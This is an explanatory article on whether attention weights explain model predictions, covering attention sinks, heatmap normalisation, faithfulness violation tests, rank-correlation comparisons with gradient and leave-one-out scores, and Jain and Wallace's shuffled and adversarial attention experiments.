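The usual explanation is that softmax makes the weights sum to one even when a head has nothing useful to add. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, gives the example of a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise puts its weight on the start marker. Suppose a head like this processes 100 tokens with no apostrophe among them, and each token gets a score of 0. Softmax gives every token a weight of 0.01, and the head adds the average of 100 irrelevant vectors. But if the first token gets a score of 10, its weight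 is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 99} \approx 0.996$$

If the first token also has a very short value vector, a large weight on it effectively turns the head off, because the head then adds almost nothing.

Ran-Milo proves that some tasks require this. In one, a model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model with near-zero error has to put nearly all its weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. Otherwise some weight would fall on ordinary tokens, and the output could be zero only if their value vectors were close to zero. The model would then have nothing to average at the trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task without a sink, using attention weights that need not sum to one.

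Experiments with language models support this. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) replaced softmax with a function that does not normalise the weights, and no sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) kept softmax but added a gate that can shut off a head's output, which removed the sinks from models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. In the larger model, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). The modified softmax in *Softpick* (2025) lets a head give every token a weight of exactly zero. On one input, the map of such a head was blank, while the map from an ordinary softmax model had a bright column at the first token.

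A sink can absorb unneeded weight and also offset what other tokens add to a head's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector in LLaMA-3.1-8B pointed slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the others had an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another. A head's output was therefore smallest when the sink had much of the weight but not all of it. In an exaggerated example, the other tokens' vectors average 1 along some direction and the sink's vector is −0.5. With two thirds of the weight on the sink, the output is ⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × 0.5 = 0. With all the weight on the sink, it is −0.5. Perplexity rose steadily as the researchers shrank the sink's value vector towards zero, so the vector affected the model's predictions even though it was short. They think it cancels the accumulated effect of many small weights on irrelevant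 tokens.

### What a sink does to the colours

Sinks cause problems for maps because the largest weight usually sets the colour scale. *MINT* (2025), a paper on vision-language models, describes a common method that subtracts the smallest weight from every weight, divides the results by the difference between the largest and smallest weights, and converts them to colours. The table applies this method to invented weights for a short film review, where 0 is the palest colour and 1 the strongest.

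| | Start marker | a | brilliant | and | moving | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Colour on the full map | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colour without the marker | – | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

On the full map, the review looks blank. The usual fix is to remove the sink and rescale the remaining weights, which makes "brilliant" and "moving" stand out. *LLM as Effective Streaming Processor* (2025) shows a map with and without its sink, then stretches each column to the full range of colours. A word whose weights run from 0.001 to 0.002 then gets the same range of colours as one whose weights run from 0.1 to 0.2.

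Researchers also make this correction when they use attention weights for purposes other than visualization. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention to set how much each response token counts in training. It resets the weights on the first few tokens to the average and rescales the others, because responses usually seemed, on manual inspection, to open with unimportant stock phrases.

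Rescaling restores the contrast but hides how active the head was. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

$$o \approx (1 - \alpha_{\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde\alpha_j v_j$$

where $\tilde\alpha_j$ are the rescaled weights. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the factor in front as a gate. In the film review it is 0.10. Another head might put only 0.10 on the marker and share the other 0.90 among the words in the same proportions. Its cleaned map would be identical, but if the value vectors were the same too, it would add nine times as much to the output. A caption should therefore give the sink's weight whenever the figure leaves the sink out.

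### Bright patches in the background

In vision-language models, some image patches also act as sinks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 put large weights on the same few patches whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Most of these patches were in the background. The patches' hidden states had extreme values in the same two entries as the hidden state of the text's start marker.

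When Kang and colleagues blocked attention to these patches, LLaVA's performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random patches lowered it considerably. They also moved the sinks' weight onto the rest of the image. This slightly improved results when limited to heads that already attended to relevant parts of the image. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they report. That fits the idea of an off switch, because moving the weight would turn on heads that had been idle.

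Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found strong image sinks in seven of ten newer models. In four of these, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. The sinks' key vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink, usually the first token. When Zhang and colleagues removed the component in that direction from each image sink's key and left its value vector unchanged, the attention went back to the text sink and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports a similar shift in one example, where text sinks took up about 95% of the attention that had been on the image sinks.

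These results are compatible with the finding that LLaMA's first token is useful. Removing an image sink leaves the text sink in place to serve the same function, whereas shrinking the text sink's value vector removes its contribution.

Cleaning changed the maps much more than the answers. Before cleaning, the brightest patch in the four models' maps was never on the object the question asked about. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images. Zhang and colleagues then cropped the region with the most attention and gave the crop to the model. With Qwen3-VL-8B, crops chosen from the raw map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for crops from the cleaned map.

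Google's Gemma 4 is an exception. In most of its layers, tokens attend only to nearby tokens, and the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. In those layers, a few image patches act as sinks instead and receive 63% to 81% of the attention within the image. Unlike the other models' sinks, these patches have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the layers' output, and editing their keys noticeably changed the model's answers. Removing them from a map would hide something the model uses, so it helps to check how much a bright patch contributes before blanking it out.

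Changing the question is a simple way to find candidates. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, the old and new sets of sinks overlapped by 73% to 92%. In the model examined in *SAGE* (2026), the early and final layers highlighted nearly the same regions for three different prompts, while the middle layers responded to the prompt.

### Highlighted items that push against the answer

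Attention weights are never negative, so a map uses the same colour for items that support the answer and items that count against it. For example, a classifier might add up weighted scores and call a review positive if the total is above zero. If "good" has a score of 2 and a weight of 0.55, and "horrible" has a score of −3 and a weight of 0.45, the total is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. The classifier calls the review negative, even though the brightest word on the map, "good", counts towards a positive answer.

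A contribution weight might not show this either. Its sign shows whether a position's contribution points in broadly the same direction as the layer's output vector, not whether it supports the answer. Checking for support requires tracing the effect through to the answer's score, as ALTI-Logit does for text generators, or removing the item and seeing how the score changes.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, took the second approach. Their test works as follows:

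1. Find the item $x^*$ to which the explanation gives the largest score, ignoring the sign.
2. Record the model's confidence in its original answer, $f(x)_{\hat y}$.
3. Remove the item and record the confidence in the same answer again.
4. Compute the change, $\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$.
5. Count a violation if the explanation's score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs.

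Raw attention scores are always positive, so a violation means that the model became more confident without its most highlighted item. In the review example, confidence in "negative" starts at 0.56. If deleting "good" leaves all the weight on "horrible", confidence rises to 0.95, so $\Delta C$ is −0.39, which is a violation.

Liu and colleagues removed items by cutting them out, by setting their attention weights to zero, and by replacing them with a mask (a vector of zeros for an image region), then averaged the results of the three methods. They tested six simpler attention models and two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, across nine datasets, including reviews, news, pairs of questions, and questions about images. They tested the transformers only on questions about images. The table gives the share of inputs with a violation.

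| Explanation | Simpler models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4% |
| Partial LRP (relevance scores for the last layer's heads) | – | 46.1% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's relevance method | – | 26.5% |
| Generic Attention Attribution (attention × gradient in all layers) | – | 21.2% |

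Every method produced some violations. In the transformers, the results for raw attention, rollout, partial LRP and the length-based measure were all within five percentage points of those for random scores. The methods that did better all use gradients, which estimate how the answer's score would change if an attention weight grew slightly. A gradient can be negative, so these methods can mark an item as counting against the answer.

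Liu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the gradient's sign, but their breakdown suggests that the sign is only part of the reason. On AG News, a set of news articles, raw attention had violations on 28% of inputs. Multiplying attention by only the gradient's sign lowered this to 18%, multiplying by only its size lowered it to 7%, and using both lowered it to 3%. Multiplying by only the size leaves every score positive, so the size must have helped by picking a different top item, one more likely to support the answer.

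The test is harsh because it counts a rise in confidence from 0.900 to 0.901 as a violation just as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and because removing an item can produce an input unlike anything in training. It is also lenient because it checks only the top item, so a map can pass with every other colour wrong. For the two transformers, raw attention came from the last layer, where information has already spread between positions, so the high violation rate may partly reflect the choice of layer.

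The test also treats every word highlighted by raw attention as support for the answer, but the weights don't show whether a word counted for or against it. A map could correctly show that "good" affected the classifier and still fail the test if the word counted against the answer. Many readers also interpret highlights as support, though, and the 45.4% is the relevant figure for them.

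## Comparing maps with other measures of importance

The violation test checks only the brightest item on a map. To check the whole map, researchers score every word's importance by another method and see whether the attention weights rank the words similarly. Jain and Wallace ran the best-known comparison of this kind. They concluded from it and from an experiment on swapped attention weights that attention is not explanation.

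### Gradient and leave-one-out scores

A gradient score measures how much the output would change if a word's input changed very slightly. A classifier receives each word as a long list of zeros with a single 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary. If raising the 1 to 1.01 moves the output from 0.900 to 0.902, the gradient is 0.002/0.01 = 0.2. A leave-one-out score measures what happens when someone deletes the word altogether. In symbols, the two scores for the word $w$ at position $t$ are

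$$g_t = \left|\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_{t,w}}\right|, \qquad \Delta\hat y_t = \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(x_{-t}),\ \hat y(x)\big)$$

where $x_{-t}$ is the text without that word. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the summed absolute difference between two output distributions. If deleting "waste" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.01 to 0.16, the probability of "negative" falls from 0.99 to 0.84, and the score is 0.15. For text generators, the output is usually the log-probability of a generated word, and researchers often mask a word instead of deleting it, a method that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) lists as occlusion.

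Both scores ignore the direction of the change, so a map can agree perfectly with them even when a bright word counts against the answer. This comparison therefore can't detect the problem the violation test was designed to find.

A word can affect a classifier's output through the hidden states or by changing the attention weights. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, to measure how much the output would change if the word changed but its attention weight stayed the same as on the map. Leave-one-out scores include both effects, because the model computes new weights for the shortened text.

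To compare the scores with attention, they used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation. It looks at every pair of words in a text and counts the pairs that both scores put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose the attention weights rank "waste" first, "time" second and "what" last, while the gradients rank "waste" first, "what" second and "time" last. Two of the three pairs of words are in the same order and one is reversed, so $\tau$ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The value is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A value of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order.

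### The 2019 experiment

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers on twelve datasets, using a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, followed by one attention step. Seven datasets were for text classification: two of film reviews, two of hospital records (one for diabetes and one for anaemia), and one each of tweets about drug side effects, posts about hockey or baseball, and news articles. Four were for answering questions about news articles or short artificial stories. The last, SNLI, was for inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

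For contrast, they also trained simpler models in which each hidden state depends only on the word at its own position. Attention then averages these states as usual. The table gives the mean $\tau$ for some of the datasets, with a range where the classes differed.

| Dataset | Gradients, recurrent model | Gradients, averaging model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
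| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| News articles | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about news | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions about stories (two facts) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Across all datasets, the mean correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent models and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging models, so the two ranges did not overlap. For the review in which "waste" stands out, $\tau$ was 0.29, so attention and gradients ordered about 65% of word pairs the same way.

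Many of the weak correlations were statistically significant, but this mostly reflects the length of the texts. For full-length film reviews, which average 179 words, the mean $\tau$ was 0.37 and the correlation was significant in nearly every review. For single sentences averaging 19 words, the mean was slightly higher, but the correlation was significant in only 58–59%.

The contrast between the two kinds of model suggests that the encoder causes much of the disagreement. Jain and Wallace themselves suspect context mixing, and the formulas for the gradients show why it matters. With the attention weights held fixed and $z$ as the total score before the output function $\sigma$, the gradient for the averaging model is

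$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_{t,w}} = \sigma'(z)\ \alpha_t\ \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_{t,w}}$$

and for the recurrent model it is

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_{t,w}} = \sigma'(z) \sum_s \alpha_s\ \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_{t,w}}$$

In the averaging model, the gradient score contains the word's own attention weight $\alpha_t$ as a factor, so some agreement is built in, and $\tau$ is below 1 only because words also differ in how strongly their states affect the output. In the recurrent model, a word can affect the output through the state at any position, so its own weight may matter little. The high correlations for averaging models are therefore weaker evidence for attention than they appear, but they show that the method can detect agreement where it is expected.

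For classification, the averaging models performed about as well as the recurrent ones, so someone who wants a readable map could choose the simpler averaging model. The averaging models did much worse at question answering.

Wiegreffe and Pinter call the paper's correlation experiments "convincing" and don't challenge them, though they dispute much of the rest of the paper. Others have since questioned both the correlation coefficient and the scores that the experiments compare attention with.

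### Noise among unimportant words

Kendall's $\tau$ counts every pair of words equally, including the many pairs in which neither word matters. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives an invented example with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two methods score "great" at 1.00 and 0.80. Both give the other six words scores from 0.01 to 0.06, but in opposite orders. The methods agree on the order of the words in the six pairs that include "great" and disagree on the other fifteen, so $\tau$ is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. The correlation is negative even though the two coloured maps would look the same to a reader.

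Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this shortcoming and offered two replies. First, gradient scores and leave-one-out scores correlated with each other more strongly than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average (SNLI was the exception). If unimportant words were adding noise, they should have lowered that correlation too. Second, the correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores was about 0.375 higher in the averaging models than in the recurrent models, though noise should have affected both.

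These replies make it unlikely that noise explains the whole result, but they don't show that the disagreement involves words a reader would notice. Gradient and leave-one-out scores both measure effects on the output, so they might agree even on the order of a hundred words that have tiny effects and would all look blank on the map. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might agree with the other scores on the top few words, but they see no obvious way to decide how many words to count.

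*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) asked 25 people who use model explanations in their work when they consider two explanations to disagree. They typically looked at the five to ten items ranked most important, and 18 of them paid close attention to the order of those items. The participants cared much less about the exact scores.

Another remedy is Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores instead of their ranks. It is 0.99 for the Rashomon sentence. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) used it for recurrent classifiers and found an average correlation of 0.71 between attention and gradients on the one-sentence film reviews, where Jain and Wallace had reported a $\tau$ of about 0.4. Training the model to keep its hidden states more distinct raised the correlation to 0.83. That is a relative increase of 17%, but the average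 across the paper's datasets was 65%, so the ordinary model must have started lower on some of the others.

Pearson's correlation has the opposite weakness, because one large score can determine the result. Without "great", the two methods' scores for the Rashomon sentence would have a correlation of −1. Pearson's correlation is therefore a reasonable choice for testing the claim that "great" drove the output, but a poor one for testing a claim about how the other words compare.

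Some measures make agreement look better than it is. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared an image model's attention weights with importance scores on 10,000 pictures. For most pictures, Kendall's $\tau$ was only about 0.05, while the cosine similarity was above 0.7. The high cosine is weak evidence of agreement because none of the numbers can be negative. Even two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. The paper rightly describes the consistency as weak.

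### Attention in speech models

In speech recognition, developers use attention weights to work out when each word was spoken. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested whether the weights also show which parts of a recording affect the output. They used Pearson's correlation because of the problem with near-zero scores.

The study used three models, each with an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the text. The smallest has 125 million parameters and six decoder layers with eight attention heads each, and was trained from scratch to transcribe English. The other two, from the FAMA family, have 474 million and 878 million parameters. They transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. The test recordings came from the European Parliament and included about three hours of English and six of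 Italian.

The input is a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder shortens it fourfold, so each attention weight covers about 40 milliseconds and has no frequency dimension. The researchers made the reference map for the input with a method called SPES, as follows:

1. Group neighbouring cells of the spectrogram that have similar energy.
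2. Set each group to zero with a probability of one half, and run the model on the result.
3. Measure how far the probabilities for each output word move.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times and give each cell a score based on the changes that occurred when it was masked.
5. To match the attention weights, keep only the highest score in each 40-millisecond slice.

In preliminary tests, taking the average instead of the highest score in the final step lowered the correlation for the last decoder layer from 0.582 to 0.466. Important sounds often occupy a narrow band of frequencies, and averaging dilutes their scores.

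They made a second reference map by randomly setting the encoder's hidden states, rather than the sound, to zero. Since attention applies directly to these states, mixing inside the encoder can't reduce the agreement. The table shows the correlations for the English-only model.

| Attention weights | With the input reference | With the encoder-output reference |
|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.521 | – |
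| Best layer, heads averaged | 0.588 | 0.745 |
| All layers and heads averaged | 0.577 | 0.752 |

Single heads ranged from −0.021 to 0.521. Averaging the eight heads of the last layer gave the best result, 0.588, though none of those heads exceeded 0.517 alone. Averaging probably helps because the heads share some information about the input, while their differences partly cancel out. A paper that prints one head's map could therefore show the input's importance much less accurately than one that prints an average, even for the same model and recording.

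In the larger models, the best correlations with the input reference were between 0.485 and 0.639, depending on the languages and the task, with the highest for English transcription. For the encoder outputs, the best correlations across all three models were between about 0.52 and 0.75. This improvement suggests that mixing within the encoder explains part of the gap, but not all of it.

Papi and colleagues interpret these numbers as shares, writing that attention captures about 50% of input relevance and, at best, 52–75% of relevance at the encoder's output. A correlation coefficient doesn't measure that. If a map gives three slices of sound weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but their true shares of the effect are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the correlation is exactly 1 even though 40% of the weight is in the wrong place. Squaring the coefficient doesn't give a share of relevance either. It gives the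 share of variance in one set of scores that a straight line through the other explains, which is 35% for 0.588 and 57% for 0.752. "Half explanation" is therefore best read as a loose description of moderate agreement.

The study also includes a deletion test, which doesn't depend on correlation. The researchers silenced the recording step by step, starting with the parts a map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the transcription got worse. The maximum score is 100, and higher is better. For the English-only model, attention scored 41.2, the reference map reduced to the same resolution scored 52.9, and the full reference map scored 91.3.

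Most of the difference between 41.2 and 91.3 comes from resolution, because the full map can pick out the frequencies that carry speech and no attention map of this kind can. At the same resolution the gap is 11.7 points, which is the fairer measure of how much worse attention ranks the moments in the recording. The researchers give no score for silencing moments at random, so it is unclear how much better than chance 41.2 is.

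The comparison probably favours the reference map somewhat, since both SPES and the deletion test work by setting parts of the spectrogram to zero. SPES has done well on this kind of test, scoring 75 to 80 on English transcription in *SPES* (2024), compared with 65 for an earlier technique. But making the reference maps for the English-only model took about 27 hours, while transcribing the recordings and extracting the attention weights took two and a half minutes. Papi and colleagues call their reference a silver standard and suggest using attention as an additional signal that takes little compute, not as a replacement.

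### Importance measures that disagree with one another

Comparing attention with other importance scores tests its faithfulness only if those scores are faithful. Jain and Wallace say the scores they compared it with should not count as ground truth. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) generalizes this objection. Leave-one-out is also a way of assigning importance to words, so comparing another method with it measures how similar the two are, not whether either is faithful.

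If several independent measures agreed closely and only attention differed, that would still count against attention. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, and again Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked whether they do. They used five measures:

- LIME masks random words many times and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual text.
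- DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the text with its activity on a blank input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on the previous two methods to approximate Shapley values, which divide the output among the words according to each word's average effect when one adds the words in every possible order.

They applied these to a recurrent classifier like Jain and Wallace's and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 500 texts from each of five datasets. For DistilBERT, they used rollout as the attention map. The table gives the average Kendall's $\tau$, leaving out pairs in which one method builds on the other. (The figures for single datasets are averages of their published correlations.)

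| | Measures with one another | Measures with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, all five datasets | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Recurrent, long film reviews | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Recurrent, inference (SNLI) | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| DistilBERT, all five datasets | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| DistilBERT, long film reviews | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| DistilBERT, inference (SNLI) | 0.10 | 0.17 |

For recurrent models on film reviews, these results support Jain and Wallace, because the other measures largely agree with one another but not with attention. For inference, the measures agree slightly more with attention than with one another, and Jain and Wallace also found their exception on this task. For DistilBERT, the other measures don't agree with one another, so a low correlation with attention is almost no evidence about attention in particular.

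Part of the disagreement may again come from unimportant words. In one sentence that Neely and colleagues print, all the maps except one highlight "technically", but the average $\tau$ is 0.01. They report similar results with Pearson's correlation, while Jukić and colleagues found that it was consistently higher. In their DistilBERT models, the average agreement between measures was 0.15 to 0.18 with Kendall's $\tau$ and 0.28 to 0.36 with Pearson's correlation, which is about twice as high but still weak.

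Two measures can also disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. In "a brilliant and moving film", where either adjective alone supports nearly the same prediction as both, leave-one-out gives each adjective a score of 0.02. A Shapley value averages an adjective's effect when the other is present, 0.02, and when it is absent, 0.43, which gives 0.225. If removing a third word always lowered the probability by 0.03, leave-one-out would rank that word above both adjectives, but the Shapley value would rank it below them.

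This can't explain everything, though. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same quantity, yet their $\tau$ for DistilBERT on one-sentence film reviews was only 0.04, so at least one of them must approximate it poorly there.

Plain gradients may be a particularly weak reference for large language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared them with two methods that pass relevance backwards through the network. In a test that altered the input in 60 cases where a model had failed, the gradient method had a "fix rate" of 96.7%, compared with 100% for the other two, a difference of two cases. The gradient scores were also more diffuse.

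Sometimes another method differs from the rest more than attention does. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of text summarisation, found that LIME tended to differ from the other methods, while attention and Grad-SHAP had the highest Spearman rank correlation of any pair, 0.44.

Jukić and colleagues sorted texts by how consistently a model had classified them correctly during training, and found that importance measures agreed less on easy texts than on ambiguous ones. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, the average correlation between measures was 0.28 for easy texts and 0.48 for ambiguous ones. They suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its label that small changes hardly affect the output, which leaves the measures little to detect. Authors tend to print clear examples, so inspected examples may be the ones for which the choice of measure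 matters most.

Tutek and Šnajder had penalised hidden states for drifting from their words to improve attention maps. The same penalty also made the other importance measures agree more closely. On short film reviews, the average Pearson correlation between measures rose from 0.65 to 0.86 for the recurrent model and from 0.28 to 0.60 for DistilBERT. Hidden states that mix in information from other words may therefore be a problem for importance measures in general. But the measures could also agree more because they share an error, and Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to rule this out.

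Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging attention by rank correlation. In 2022, they suggested instead trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. This approach would show only which maps are plausible.

### Other reference scores

Attention weights can correlate strongly with a different measure of importance, how much the hidden states reveal about the model's output. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, grouped the hidden states with the highest attention weight in each text, then those with the next highest, and so on, and estimated the mutual information between each group and the output. For recurrent models with the kind of attention Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, the ranks of the attention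 weights and the mutual information had an average correlation of 0.92. With the dot-product attention that transformers use, the average across encoders was only 0.45.

The 0.92 correlation is compatible with the low correlations from 2019. It concerns hidden states, which Wen and colleagues note they have not connected to the input words, and it describes averages over a whole test set. If the most attended state is usually the most informative, the averages will correlate even when many individual maps rank the states incorrectly. The correlation coefficient they used also gives extra weight to the top ranks. They found that attention was a poor guide when the weights were close together, so small differences in colour are not very reliable even on this measure.

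In a newer comparison, *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) added up the attention that each token in a document received from all later positions, across all 336 heads of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared these totals with a gradient-based measure of how strongly each token influenced the model's predictions throughout the document. Across 85 documents, the average Spearman correlation was 0.534 for raw attention and 0.635 when they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it contributed. When they paired attention from one document with influence from another, the average correlation was only 0.022.

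These correlations are fairly high, but they apply to a whole document, not to a map for one predicted word. They may also reflect the text more than the model. Maiorca and colleagues computed the same attention totals for 67 language models, and each model's totals correlated with the consensus of the others at 0.87 on average. The totals matched the influence scores of Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention mechanism, about as well as they matched a transformer's. Some tokens apparently matter to almost any language model, and attention weights from a different model would highlight many of them too.

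## Replacing the weights and watching the output

Changing the attention weights is a more direct test than comparing scores. The researcher keeps the trained model and its hidden states unchanged, puts different weights into the average, and looks at the answer. If a completely different map gives the same answer, it seems wrong to say the model gave that answer because of the original map. The second half of Jain and Wallace's argument relies on this test, and most of their dispute with Wiegreffe and Pinter is about what it proves.

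The three-word review "brilliant, moving, overlong" shows how different weights can give the same answer. Suppose the hidden states at these words would score 2, 2 and −1 on their own, and a total above zero means the review is positive.

| Weight on "brilliant" | Weight on "moving" | Weight on "overlong" | Total score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.85 | 0.86 |
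| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.70 | 0.33 |

Any weights that put a total of 0.95 on the two adjectives of praise and 0.05 on "overlong" give exactly 1.85. Longer texts leave much more freedom. For a review of 179 words, only two equations constrain the 179 weights, which must sum to one and give the right weighted total.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

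Jain and Wallace tried two ways of replacing the weights. One was to shuffle them:

1. Run the model on a text and record its hidden states, attention weights and output.
2. Assign the same weights to the positions in a random order, leaving the hidden states alone.
3. Compute the new output and its total variation distance (TVD) from the original one.
4. Do this 100 times and take the median distance.

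For the film review in which "waste" stands out, shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Every dataset had texts where one word had a large weight and shuffling still made little difference.

The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights often changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words are very reliable signs of the disease, and the prediction drops when those words lose attention weight. No words are such reliable signs that a patient doesn't have diabetes, so it makes sense that the weights mattered less for negative predictions.

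The median can hide large effects. In the three-word review, two thirds of random shuffles put the 0.90 weight on "brilliant" or "moving", so the median change is zero. But the other third change the verdict from positive to negative.

Probabilities also change little when a model is very confident. The "waste" review had an output of 0.01, which corresponds to a total score of about −4.6. Lowering that score by one point changes the probability by only 0.006, while the same drop from a score of 0 takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.27. A small median change for a clear-cut review is therefore weak evidence that the weights had little effect inside the model.

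The other procedure searches for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the model's own while the output stays nearly the same. Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \beta_t \ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \beta_t}{2}$$

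It is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that share no positions. For the first two rows of the table above, it is 0.46. The search solves

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(x, \alpha),\ \hat y(x, \hat\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $\hat\alpha$ are the model's own weights. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification. It was 0.05 for question answering, where there are many possible answers and small changes to each can add up. Jain and Wallace looked for several sets of weights at once, with an extra reward for differing from one another, and recorded the largest JSD among those that met the limit.

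The adversarial weights often differed from the originals by close to the maximum of 0.69. In the "waste" review, they highlighted "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words "cannot simultaneously be responsible" for the prediction. Texts in which one word had most of the attention were only slightly more resistant, and the search still found very different weights for many of them. The diabetes records were again an exception, because when the model had predicted the disease, the adversarial weights had to stay fairly close to the originals.

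Some alternative maps are less strange than the one that highlights "was". In one of Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The search moved the weight from the second "garden" to the first and changed the output by only 0.003. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, calls the new highlight irrelevant to the question because it marks where John went. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the result unsurprising because both highlights are on the correct answer, "garden".

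### Weights that the model would not compute

Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that attention weights can't be set freely, because the model computes them with a scoring network trained together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace bypassed that network when they replaced the weights separately for each text. They did not show that any trained model would highlight "was" in that review, and they had acknowledged that the model's own scoring network might rate the adversarial weights as unlikely.

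*Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, quotes Ju and colleagues' view that a model with altered weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model", which would make the manipulation meaningless. That seems too strong, because researchers often learn what a part of a system does by setting it to a value it would not normally take. Replacing the weights while holding the hidden states fixed shows how much the output depends on the weights, given those states, but not which other maps the model could have produced.

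Wiegreffe and Pinter also reply that attention provides "*an* explanation", which need not be the only one. A binary classifier can reach the same prediction from a long review in many ways, but the model still used one of them.

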